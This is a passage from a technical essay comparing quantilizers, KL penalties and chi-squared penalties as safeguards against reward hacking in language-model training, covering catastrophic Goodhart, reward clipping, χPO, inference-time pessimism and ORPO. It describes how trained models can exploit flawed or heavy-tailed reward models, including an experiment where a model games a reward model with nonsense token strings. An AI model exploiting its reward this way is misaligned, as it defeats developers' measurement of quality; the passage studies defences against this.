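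Academic papers about the KL penalty cover its connection to quantilizers less. Rafailov and colleagues discuss the KL penalty at length but don't compare it to a quantilizer. They cite Taylor's quantilizer paper only as one of two references for the statement that people have studied overoptimization in many settings.

A later forum commenter called the penalty a more mathematically elegant version of quantilization, and said the field adopted quantilization "entirely by accident" because models produced mush without the penalty. The resemblance may have been accidental, but Ziegler and colleagues deliberately used the penalty to protect against a faulty reward as well as to prevent gibberish. The two methods also differ in more than elegance, because the penalty solves a different problem from the quantilizer's unless rewards are pass-or-fail.

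The commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* who described rejection sampling considers the optimality theorem Taylor's main contribution. Developers now routinely keep a trained model close to a safer one, so that idea no longer sets quantilizers apart. The theorem states that no other policy with the same cost bound earns more reward. Best-of-n and exact KL-constrained optimization satisfy optimality criteria of their own, so the choice of method depends on what the designer knows about possible harm. Another reader there thought it should be easy by now to build a quantilizer from a language model, but expected it to perform too poorly to be useful.

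## What a limit on KL divergence does not guarantee

Capping the probability ratio at 1/q keeps the KL divergence at or below ln(1/q), but limiting the KL divergence does not cap the ratio. That is why the 0.2-quantilizer gives the bad answer D 5% of the time and the tilted distribution at β = 1.79 gives it 49% of the time, although both are 1.61 nats from the reference model. The difference grows as the bad answer becomes rarer, so a KL limit protects least against harms that the reference model would almost never cause.

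### A one-in-a-billion act

Suppose the reference model does something disastrous in one answer out of a billion. A 0.01-quantilizer makes this at most 100 times as likely, or once in ten million answers, and its KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Now take a model that commits the act in 20% of its answers and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference model. Its KL divergence is

0.2 · ln(0.2 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.8 · ln(0.8) = 3.6 nats.

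By this measure, it is closer to the reference model than the quantilizer is, although it commits the act at least two million times as often as the quantilizer does. The act is 200 million times as likely as under the reference model, but the natural logarithm of 200 million is only about 19, and this value has a weight of 0.2 in the average.

The next table gives the highest possible frequency of a harmful act under each kind of limit.

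| Base probability of the act | 0.01-quantilizer | KL limit of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in 10 | 75% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 25% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 18% |

From the first row to the last, the act becomes a billion times less likely under the reference model. The maximum probability a quantilizer can give the act falls by the same factor, while the maximum under the KL limit falls by only about three quarters.

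A small error in the reward is enough to produce such a model. If all other answers have the same score and β is 0.05, the tilted distribution gives the one-in-a-billion act a 20% probability when its score is 0.97 points higher. For a reward model trained on comparisons, a lead of that size corresponds to a prediction that people will prefer the act to another answer about 73% of the time.

### What a KL limit does guarantee

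A KL limit still restricts rare events, though weakly. If an act has probability p₀ under the reference model and p under the new policy, then

p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p₀).

For the one-in-a-billion act and a KL limit of 4.6 nats, the bound is 26%, close to the exact maximum of 25%. Halving the bound at the same KL limit requires squaring the base probability, to one in a billion billion.

A KL limit also restricts expected cost, provided that extreme costs are rare enough under the reference model. For any cost c and any positive β, a result known as the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives

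Σ π(y) · c(y) ≤ β · KL(π, π0) + β · ln Σ π0(y) · exp(c(y)/β).

The right side is useful only if the last sum is finite. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, works out what follows for several kinds of reward, and the same mathematics applies to hidden costs:

| Cost under the reference model | Largest possible rise in average cost |
|---|---|
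| Between 0 and M | M · √(KL/2) |
| Extremes no more common than for a bell curve with standard deviation σ | σ · √(2 · KL) |
| Somewhat heavier tails, with scale s | σ · √(2 · KL) + s · KL |

These bounds add a term to the reference model's average harm, whereas Taylor's bound multiplies it. If the one-in-a-billion act does a million points of harm and nothing else does any, the reference model's average harm is 0.001 points. The 0.01-quantilizer's average is at most 0.1 points, but a model within 4.6 nats of the reference model can average about 250,000. The first bound in the table doesn't help here because it already reaches M, the maximum possible harm, at 2 nats.

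The second bound is more useful at the distances common in training. If harm has a standard deviation of 1 point, a model 10 nats away can cause at most 4.5 points more harm on average. But to use this bound, the designer has to know how harm is distributed, including extremes that nobody has observed.

The same formula also limits benefits. According to Mroueh, it explains why reward gains in RLHF experiments grow roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, which Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account did not explain. No training algorithm can exceed this limit if the rewards have bell-curve tails under the reference model. The gain in true reward can be even smaller if the reward model increasingly overestimates answers as the trained model moves away from the reference model.

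A tight enough KL penalty can still make a flawed reward useful. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed proxy reward. Under their conditions, such an agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer has conveyed an impractically large amount of information about what people want. But they also prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law": however little the designer conveys, some proxy and some strength of KL penalty let the agent do better on average than a safe baseline.

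The theorem does not provide a way to find the right penalty strength. It also assumes a much safer baseline than a language model. That baseline is a uniform distribution over a finite set of policies that are equally good on average, and the KL penalty rules out every policy outside that set. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, including disastrous text.

### Heavy-tailed error and catastrophic Goodhart

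The sum in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality can be infinite for every β, in which case the inequality gives no limit. This happens when the quantity is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values are not exponentially rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. X is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the chance that it exceeds x, multiplied by exp(tx), grows without bound as x increases.

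Their first theorem states that if a reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy has an average reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen positive number. To construct one, they pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, scaling all those outcomes evenly. Since each of these rewards exceeds t, together they contribute at least c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

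(c/t) · ln(1 / base probability of exceeding t).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. Each policy below raises the average error by about 15 points.

| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
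| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

Making the exploited errors rarer and more extreme reduces the KL divergence without reducing the gain. This doesn't work if the error has a light tail. For example, if the error exceeded t with probability exp(−t), raising its average by 15 points would require a KL divergence of at least 12.2 nats.

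The construction carries over to language models because adding a token to a text has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can therefore scale the probability of each text by a factor that depends only on its reward. With such a reward, the KL-penalized objective has no maximum, because the sum Z is infinite and the tilted distribution does not exist.

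If the true value V is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference model's as the KL divergence approaches zero. The proxy reward can then grow without limit while the model ends up no more useful than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the theorem concerns a failure to improve rather than a disaster. If V is heavy-tailed too, a KL limit hardly restricts its average, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same result, notes that the average could even fall without limit.

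Such a model would be hard to recognize from its answers, since it would nearly always behave like the reference model and only occasionally produce an answer with an enormous score.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but it does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the KL divergence and the reward would both grow, which might still improve the true value. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. In their informal model, a system can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme each exploit is. Once the average reward is large, the system gains more reward by giving up quality to make the exploits more extreme than by making them less frequent. They therefore expect the true value to end up near its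 starting point, but they do not prove it.

### When light-tailed error does no harm

Kwa and colleagues also prove an opposite result for light-tailed V and X. If the two are independent and V has no upper limit, the average true value under the tilted distribution grows without limit as β approaches zero.

If V and X are independent, the true value V has the same distribution at a given β as it would under a perfect reward. This is because the factor exp((V + X)/β) in the tilted distribution splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so V and X are adjusted separately.

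Some of the allowed KL divergence still goes into selecting for error. Suppose the true value V and the error X are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Selecting for error then uses nine tenths of the KL divergence, so at 10 nats the average true value rises by 1.4 points, compared with 4.5 points under a perfect reward.

Tail weight also matters without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that picks at random among answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. If V and the error X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average of V returns to its ordinary level as the threshold rises. A very high proxy reward then almost always comes from an extreme error, so it is weak evidence about V. If X instead has a sufficiently light tail, such as a bell curve's, and V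 has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit.

A quantilizer with a tiny q therefore gains almost nothing from a score with heavy-tailed error, but Taylor's bound on its harm still holds. In their forum post, Kwa and colleagues recommend a cap on every probability ratio, "similar to quantilizers", as one remedy, because it still yields some improvement in true value. This is consistent with the theorem, since the improvement disappears only as the cap becomes very loose. They also distinguish their question, which is when a system can do better than the base distribution, from Taylor's question of how to avoid doing much worse.

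The favorable result depends on the assumption of independence, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge real reward models seem to violate. In their example, V follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The error follows a wider bell curve when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. It averages zero at every level of V and is never heavy-tailed. But the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors, so the average true value cannot exceed 1 in the limit as the threshold rises.

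*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines whether over-optimizing the measure is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. In one of its cases, large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is small, and optimizing the measure drives the goal toward zero. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this case, so a designer cannot judge the danger from tail weight alone.

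### The tails of real reward models

To find out whether heavy tails occur in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference model than one that picks tokens at random.

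The OpenAssistant scores for random tokens and the Starling scores for Llama's texts roughly followed a bell curve. Starling's scores for random tokens had more extreme values than a bell curve would, including one outlier, but a standard estimate of tail weight was consistent with a light tail.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme end of a distribution, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method developed for finding prompts that defeat safety training. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. The KL penalty would work well here, since even the logarithm of such a small probability is large in magnitude. But the search covered very little of the space of possible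 texts, and a harmful act that many different texts could carry out may be far more probable than any one of them.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that current reward models probably have light-tailed error. If so, heavy tails do not explain the overoptimization that others, including Stiennon and colleagues, observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is instead dependence between a reward model's error and an answer's true quality, since answers whose reward has a large error may also have features that people dislike. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have heavier tails than the ones they tested, or that a better search might find heavy tails in open models too.

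According to the forum post, heavy tails are likely to be more common when rewards depend on events in the world. For example, wealth and investment returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent that exploits a flaw in a physics simulator can produce values thousands of times larger than normal. One reader objected that a model must usually encounter extreme rewards during training before it can learn to seek them, and that developers would easily notice such outliers. The author accepted the criticism and changed the description of detection from "impossible" to "difficult". The author was mainly concerned about future training methods that optimize better and are harder for people to inspect.

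The objection has some force for language models. Ziegler and colleagues used two million training answers. If the model never changed, that many answers would have only a 0.2% chance of including a one-in-a-billion act. But this protection comes from sampling a limited number of answers, and it weakens if training first makes similar answers more common.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on scores from a small reward model and used a stronger reward model as the judge of true quality. To make the reward's tails heavier, they raised the size of each training score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. With a KL penalty, the judge's scores first rose and then collapsed as the model drifted, while the training reward generally kept rising. A penalty that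 weighs large probability ratios more heavily kept the judge's scores much more stable.

The transformation changes the scale of the scores as well as the tail. At the 8th power, a score of 3 becomes 6,561. Since β stayed at 1, part of the collapse may come from a penalty that was too weak for the new scale. Best-of-n and a quantilizer would choose exactly as before, because the transformation doesn't change the ranking.

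In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the scores unchanged but let the trained model exploit the reward model directly. They gave the reward model the numerical codes of the trained model's tokens, without the prompt. Because the two models used different vocabularies, strings that were nonsense as text could earn high rewards. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavy upper tail, and a separate reward model's scores for the decoded text rose and then fell. Training can therefore create heavy tails by finding a reward model's weaknesses, even if its scores for ordinary text look harmless. The setup made the reward model unusually easy to exploit, so the result is weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training.

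### Clipping the reward

A designer can rule out heavy tails by clipping the reward to a fixed range. Mroueh notes that most reward models are unbounded because their last layer can output any number. With clipping, the exact optimum also makes no output more than exp(range/β) times as likely as it was under the original model.

For a range of 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is about 22,000. The one-in-a-billion act then occurs at most once in 45,000 answers, and the expected cost is at most 22,000 times the reference model's. This is the same kind of guarantee as Taylor's, but it is as loose as a quantilizer's with q = 0.000045. To guarantee a cap of 100 with the same range, the designer would need a β of at least 0.22.

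The cap on the probability ratio can be tighter, depending on where the upper limit on the score lies. All answers that reach the limit have the same score, so they have the same probability ratio, which is the highest of any answer. If they make up a share q of the base distribution, that ratio cannot exceed 1/q for any β, because their probabilities would otherwise add up to more than 1.

Clipping the scores of answers A to D at 3, for example, gives the same score to C and D, which together have a probability of 0.2 under the base distribution. At β = 1.79, the chance of D falls from 48.7% to 1.9%. As β approaches zero, the chance of D rises toward 5% but never exceeds it, and the policy approaches the 0.2-quantilizer. A developer would need to estimate a separate clipping limit for each prompt, as with rejection sampling.

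Adjusting β is a poor substitute for clipping when one score is extreme. Suppose a model can write a million ordinary sentences and one adversarial sentence, all equally likely. The ordinary sentences score between 0 and 100, and the adversarial one scores 100,000. At β = 5,000, the tilted distribution produces the adversarial sentence 99.8% of the time. At β = 10,000, that falls to 2%, but the best ordinary sentence is then just 1% more likely than the worst. With scores clipped at 100, the adversarial sentence is no more likely than the best ordinary one, so the designer can use a much smaller β.

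Clipping has to apply to each answer's score because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, limiting only the average reward makes matters worse. Once a model has nearly reached the limit through a few enormous scoring errors, it can raise the objective further only by reducing its KL divergence, which returns its ordinary behavior to that of the reference model. Clipping can also discard important information. For example, if a stock-trading agent's rewards are clipped, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward.

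The cap of exp(range/β) also depends on the fact that, in text generation, choosing a token fully determines the next state. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, shows that the argument for the cap fails when an action can have several possible results. At each step, the optimal policy raises the probability of an action according to how much the action improves the expected future. When every action has only one possible result, these adjustments cancel from one step to the next until only the total reward remains, but chance events disrupt this cancellation. Liu proves a weaker limit, under which an event's probability can rise to at most a constant times a fractional power of its base probability. If that power were one half, a probability of one in a billion could rise to about one in 32,000, times the constant.

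Even in text generation, a model that is only close to the optimum can far exceed the cap. At β = 0.1, a model whose training objective is only 0.05 points below the maximum can be 0.5 nats from the optimum, the tilted distribution. If the optimum commits the one-in-a-billion act once in 45,000 answers, this model can commit it in about 7% of its answers.

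## Distance measures that restore part of the guarantee

The chi-squared divergence reacts more strongly to rare acts than KL divergence does, because it does not take the logarithm of the probability ratio. It is the average of the squared ratio under the base distribution, minus one:

χ²(π, π0) = Σ π0(y) · (π(y) / π0(y))² − 1.

The chi-squared divergence is the average squared probability ratio minus one, so it is zero for identical distributions. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the squared ratios to a fair coin's probabilities are 3.24 for heads and 0.04 for tails. Their average under the fair coin is 1.64, so the divergence is 0.64.

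One factor of π0(y) cancels in each term, so 1 + χ² is also the probability ratio averaged over the new policy's actions. If no action straddles the cutoff, a 0.01-quantilizer makes each action it takes 100 times as likely as before, so its chi-squared divergence is 99, the maximum for any policy with a ratio cap of 100. Chi-squared divergence also belongs to the family in Taylor's 2016 post, because the Rényi divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²). It therefore lies between the KL penalty at order 1 and the quantilizer at infinite order.

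### The cost bound

The expected cost of a policy is the average, under the base distribution, of the probability ratio times the cost. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of such a product to the square root of the first factor's average square, times the square root of the second's:

Σ π(y) · c(y) ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(Σ π0(y) · c(y)²).

For the 0.01-quantilizer, the first root is 10. Taylor's bound multiplies the average cost by 100, while this one multiplies the root-mean-square cost by 10. Despite its smaller factor, this bound is looser when harm is rare and extreme. For the one-in-a-billion act that does a million points of harm, the root-mean-square cost is about 32, so the bound is 316 points, compared with 0.1 under Taylor's bound and the 250,000 possible under the matching KL limit.

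| Limit matched to the 0.01-quantilizer | Value | Highest chance of a one-in-a-billion act | What the designer must know about harm under π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap | 100 | 1 in 10 million | Its average |
| Chi-squared | 99 | About 3 in 10,000 | Its average square |
| KL | 4.6 nats | About 25% | The average of its exponential |

If the act becomes 100 times rarer under the base distribution, its maximum probability falls by a factor of 10 under the chi-squared limit and by a factor of 100 under the ratio cap.

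A chi-squared limit also makes heavy-tailed error harder to exploit, because a change in the average error cannot exceed √(χ² · variance). In the earlier example, where the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, the variance is 0.75. Raising the average error by 15 points therefore requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300, but almost no KL divergence. With a tail of 1/t², however, the variance is infinite and the bound gives no limit. A ratio cap would still work, since it needs only a finite average.

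### The best policy under a chi-squared penalty

Suppose training maximizes the average proxy reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence. The best policy is

π(y) = π0(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ) / β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tilted distribution multiplies each base probability by an exponential function of the reward. This policy uses a straight line instead, and never gives answers that score below λ.

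The next table shows the policy over answers A to D that has the highest proxy reward under each limit, with each limit matched to the 0.2-quantilizer. As before, D does 20 points of harm.

| Limit | Chance of D | Average proxy reward | Proxy reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of 5 | 5.0% | 3.35 | 2.35 |
| Chi-squared of 4 | 17.6% | 3.97 | 0.45 |
| KL of 1.61 nats | 48.7% | 5.92 | −3.82 |

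If the reward has a limited range, the chi-squared penalty also caps the ratio at a usable level. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that the ratio at the optimum is at most about 1 + range/β, compared with exp(range/β) under a KL penalty. For a range of 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is about 11 under the chi-squared penalty and about 22,000 under the KL penalty. The exact optimum under the chi-squared penalty therefore satisfies Taylor's cost bound with a factor of about 11.

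Part of this difference is a matter of scale, because the same β gives the two penalties different strengths. A designer who wants a cap of 100 can choose a β of about 0.01 for chi-squared or 0.22 for KL. Taylor's optimality theorem then implies that neither policy can earn more proxy reward than the 0.01-quantilizer.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues were concerned with errors in a reward learned from a fixed set of comparisons. They put the reward's error in the place of the cost. Its average size under the new policy is then at most about

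√((1 + χ²) · mean squared error under π0).

This makes precise Ziegler and colleagues' argument that a reward model is reliable near the reference model. It also requires something a developer can estimate, by checking the reward model on fresh comparisons of the reference model's answers. Subtracting a chi-squared penalty amounts to assuming that the reward is about as wrong as the evidence allows, which reinforcement-learning theorists call pessimism.

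The χPO algorithm changes one line of DPO. DPO treats β · ln(ratio) as an answer's reward and adjusts the model until these rewards predict the labelers' choices. χPO uses β · (ratio + ln(ratio)) instead. For an answer that has become 100 times as likely, ratio + ln(ratio) is 104.6, while ln(ratio) alone is 4.6, so a much smaller change in probability can represent a strong preference. χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce an answer's probability to zero, and the formula that recovers rewards from probabilities then fails.

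With enough comparisons, χPO produces a policy that achieves nearly as much true reward as any policy with a small chi-squared divergence from the reference model. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1 + χ², where χ² is that divergence. For DPO, the number depends instead on whichever policy the model could represent that the reference model covers worst. The proof for χPO assumes that the comparisons follow the usual preference formula, that the model can represent the optimum, and that the rewards implied by its probabilities stay within a fixed range. The number of comparisons also grows exponentially with the range of the true reward.

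Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reference model that gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. One rare answer is worth 1, and another rare answer is worth 0, as is everything else. If each rare answer has a probability of 1 in 2,000, the chance that neither appears in 1,000 comparisons is about 14%. The learned reward may then swap their values. At β = 0.032, the tilted distribution would give the worthless rare answer more than 99.9% of the time, while χPO's optimum would give it less than 2% of the time. A larger β also protects DPO, but keeps more of the reference model's worthless answers.

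In the experiment, a model with a billion parameters learned to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
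| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise at DPO's usual setting (first row). χPO degrades less than DPO when β is badly chosen or the model is trained too long, although it also got worse after four passes at β = 0.05.

The ratio cap holds at the optimum, but training does not enforce it for answers missing from the data. A model could still move probability to an unseen answer, as in the three-answer example of Rafailov and colleagues. The proof rules this out only by assuming that the implied rewards stay within a fixed range. Huang and colleagues draw on pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset, and do not cite Taylor.

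### Pessimism when choosing among answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same penalty without training the language model. They first prove that no method can avoid a loss proportional to the reward model's root-mean-square error and to √(1 + χ²) for the policy the method tries to match.

Best-of-n often falls short of this standard because drawing more answers makes a good one more likely to turn up but also raises the cap of n on the probability ratio. The potential loss from reward errors grows with √n. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01, the unavoidable loss is of the order of 0.01, while the best choice of n guarantees only that the loss is at most of the order of 0.01^(2/3), or about 0.046.

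Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, first draws a batch of answers, scores them and uses the scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a batch of draws, accepts each with a probability proportional to max(0, r(y) − λ), and returns the first accepted answer. For the policy in the four-answer table, it would accept D every time, C 17% of the time, B 5% of the time and A never. A quantilizer built by rejection sampling works the same way, except that it accepts every answer above the cutoff.

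The average number of draws in the second step equals the largest probability ratio the policy could need. For a reward range of 1 and β = 0.1, that is at most 11, while sampling from the tilted distribution could take 22,000 draws. Pessimism takes somewhat more computing power than best-of-n. At an error of 0.01, it takes on the order of 100 draws to reach its best guarantee, compared with about 22 for best-of-n, ignoring constant factors. Further draws do not weaken the guarantee, because β alone controls the pessimism.

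The researchers tested both methods on mathematics and chemistry questions, with up to 8,192 draws per question. The table shows relative changes in accuracy compared with a single draw, for a weak reward model (OpenAssistant, with 1.4 billion parameters) and a stronger one (ArmoRM).

| Language model and test | Reward model | Pessimism | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, school mathematics | OpenAssistant | +0.9% | −5.6% |
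| Mistral-7B, advanced mathematics | OpenAssistant | +10.3% | −20.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini, school mathematics | ArmoRM | +12.4% | +13.1% |
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | ArmoRM | +53.2% | +63.7% |

Pessimism prevented losses with the weak reward model but sacrificed gains with the strong one. The comparison is also tilted toward pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for it but left n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well as pessimism. They attribute this to the answers being simply right or wrong, since their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case.

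To choose β in advance, a developer would need to know the reward model's error and how well the reference model covers good answers. Huang and colleagues do not cite Taylor here either, although their analysis of best-of-n includes the case where a competing policy has a ratio cap.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defends best-of-n. Block is also one of the researchers behind InferenceTimePessimism. The paper measures success by how often an answer beats one from the reference model, which depends only on how the answers are ranked. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure, and that the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than their own variant.

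Their variant is closer to Taylor's cap than a chi-squared penalty is. It penalizes the E_M-divergence, which adds up the probability by which a policy exceeds M times the base distribution:

E_M(π, π0) = Σ max(0, π(y) − M · π0(y)).

E_M is zero exactly when the policy satisfies a ratio cap of M. If E_M is small but positive, the policy's expected cost is at most M times the base distribution's, plus E_M times the largest possible cost. Sriraman and Block prove that their variant, with suitable settings, keeps its performance however many answers it draws.

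Other work has extended the mixed penalty behind χPO. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) derives a version for data that include ratings as well as comparisons, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyzes a wider class of penalties.

### Limits on the states an agent visits

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) considers agents whose actions change their surroundings. It calls a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

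If the correlation is ρ, and each reward is measured in its standard deviations under the base policy, then

true improvement ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy improvement − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)).

The proxy is the sum of a part that follows the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. By Cauchy–Schwarz, a policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), so any larger rise in the proxy must come partly from the true reward. With a correlation ρ of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence χ² of 0.25, a proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25.

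The designer has to know the correlation, and an estimate from a sample will miss disasters too rare to appear in it. The result is therefore weakest for rare disasters, the kind of harm that concerned Taylor.

Here χ² compares the policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Limiting only how much the policies' action choices differ in each situation is not enough. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward favored saving money on insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to guarantee an improvement in general.

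Their algorithm, ORPO, cannot calculate these ratios directly, so it trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from the base policy's. It converts the network's output into an estimated ratio and deducts a penalty from the reward. This method resembles the betting game that a commenter proposed in 2015 for training quantilizers. The second network requires more computation, and its estimates are least certain for situations and actions that are rare under the base policy.

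The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and higher numbers are better throughout.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
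| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the glucose task, nearly all of the improvement came from penalizing occupancy instead of actions, and using chi-squared instead of KL added little. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, occupancy and action penalties are the same. In that setting, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without a penalty. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which would be hard for a designer to find without observing the true reward.

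Laidlaw and colleagues cite Taylor's quantilizer paper among several alternative approaches to avoiding reward hacking, but do not test a quantilizer.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider ORPO's worst-case guarantee weak. They instead look for the policy that does best against the worst true reward with the given correlation. With P as the proxy improvement, they guarantee a true improvement of at least

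ρ · P − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − P²).

In the earlier example, the guarantee rises from 0.25 to 0.4. The second term is zero there because all of the policy's chi-squared divergence goes toward raising the proxy, leaving none to raise the unrelated remainder. In tests on five tasks, their policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's. The guarantee still covers only situations and actions that the base policy sometimes produces. Outside them, the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low, as Carey found for strategies that leave a quantilizer's base distribution.

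## From trusted human actions to a pretrained model

Taylor's bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, so it is useful only if that cost is low. MIRI gives the example of a system that has to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. A quantilizer will seldom choose this plan if it is very unlikely under the base distribution, however well it scores. Limits on the probability ratio, the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence all restrict how far a policy can move from the base distribution, so a policy can satisfy them and still be harmful if the base distribution is harmful.

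### Replacing the trusted human

Nobody can write down the distribution of human actions that Taylor had in mind, so a developer has to learn it from examples. One way is to train a language model on human text and prompt it with a description of a good person attempting the task.

A forum commenter pointed out that, with enough information about the person and the situation, a very accurate model may predict a single action with near certainty, leaving a quantilizer nothing to choose from. A less accurate model offers more options, but the extra ones come from its errors. Someone replied that people often fail to take an action because it didn't occur to them, not because they judged it bad. A developer could therefore vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or a random word the person has just read, and collect the resulting actions. This can still go wrong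 if a varied detail does matter, as even a small change in room temperature might when someone is deciding whether to wear a jacket.

Language models avoid this problem because they learn from many writers and seldom have enough information to identify the one they are imitating. But those writers are not a trusted group. Ziegler and colleagues used a model trained on web text as their reference model, and the InstructGPT researchers first trained theirs on demonstrations by hired labelers. This additional training makes the model's output more like that of people the developer chose and instructed, though the model still draws on what it learned from the web.

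A developer may also start from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. Its distribution partly reflects an earlier proxy reward. If the earlier training made a harmful act 1,000 times as likely, a new ratio cap of 100 allows it to become 100,000 times as likely as under the pretrained model. Hubinger and colleagues expect fine-tuning to preserve a predictor of human text if the new data resemble the pretraining data. They are more worried about training on a model's own outputs, especially those selected for high reward, because the model may learn to predict what an AI would write.

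### How a base distribution can fail

The people the model imitates may act badly. If one in 1,000 of their programs contains a deliberate security hole, up to one in 10 of a 0.01-quantilizer's programs can contain one. Taylor's theorem covers this harm because the base distribution's cost includes it. The developer can estimate that cost by inspecting examples, but a modest sample will miss rare harms.

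Imitation errors are harder to detect from the examples. Suppose people never commit some act but the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000. A 0.01-quantilizer can commit it once in 100 tries, and checking the people's conduct would not reveal the danger. The usual training objective does little to prevent such errors. Hubinger and colleagues explain that pretraining minimizes KL divergence averaged over human text, so it only indirectly penalizes text that no human would write, through the probability this text takes away from human text.

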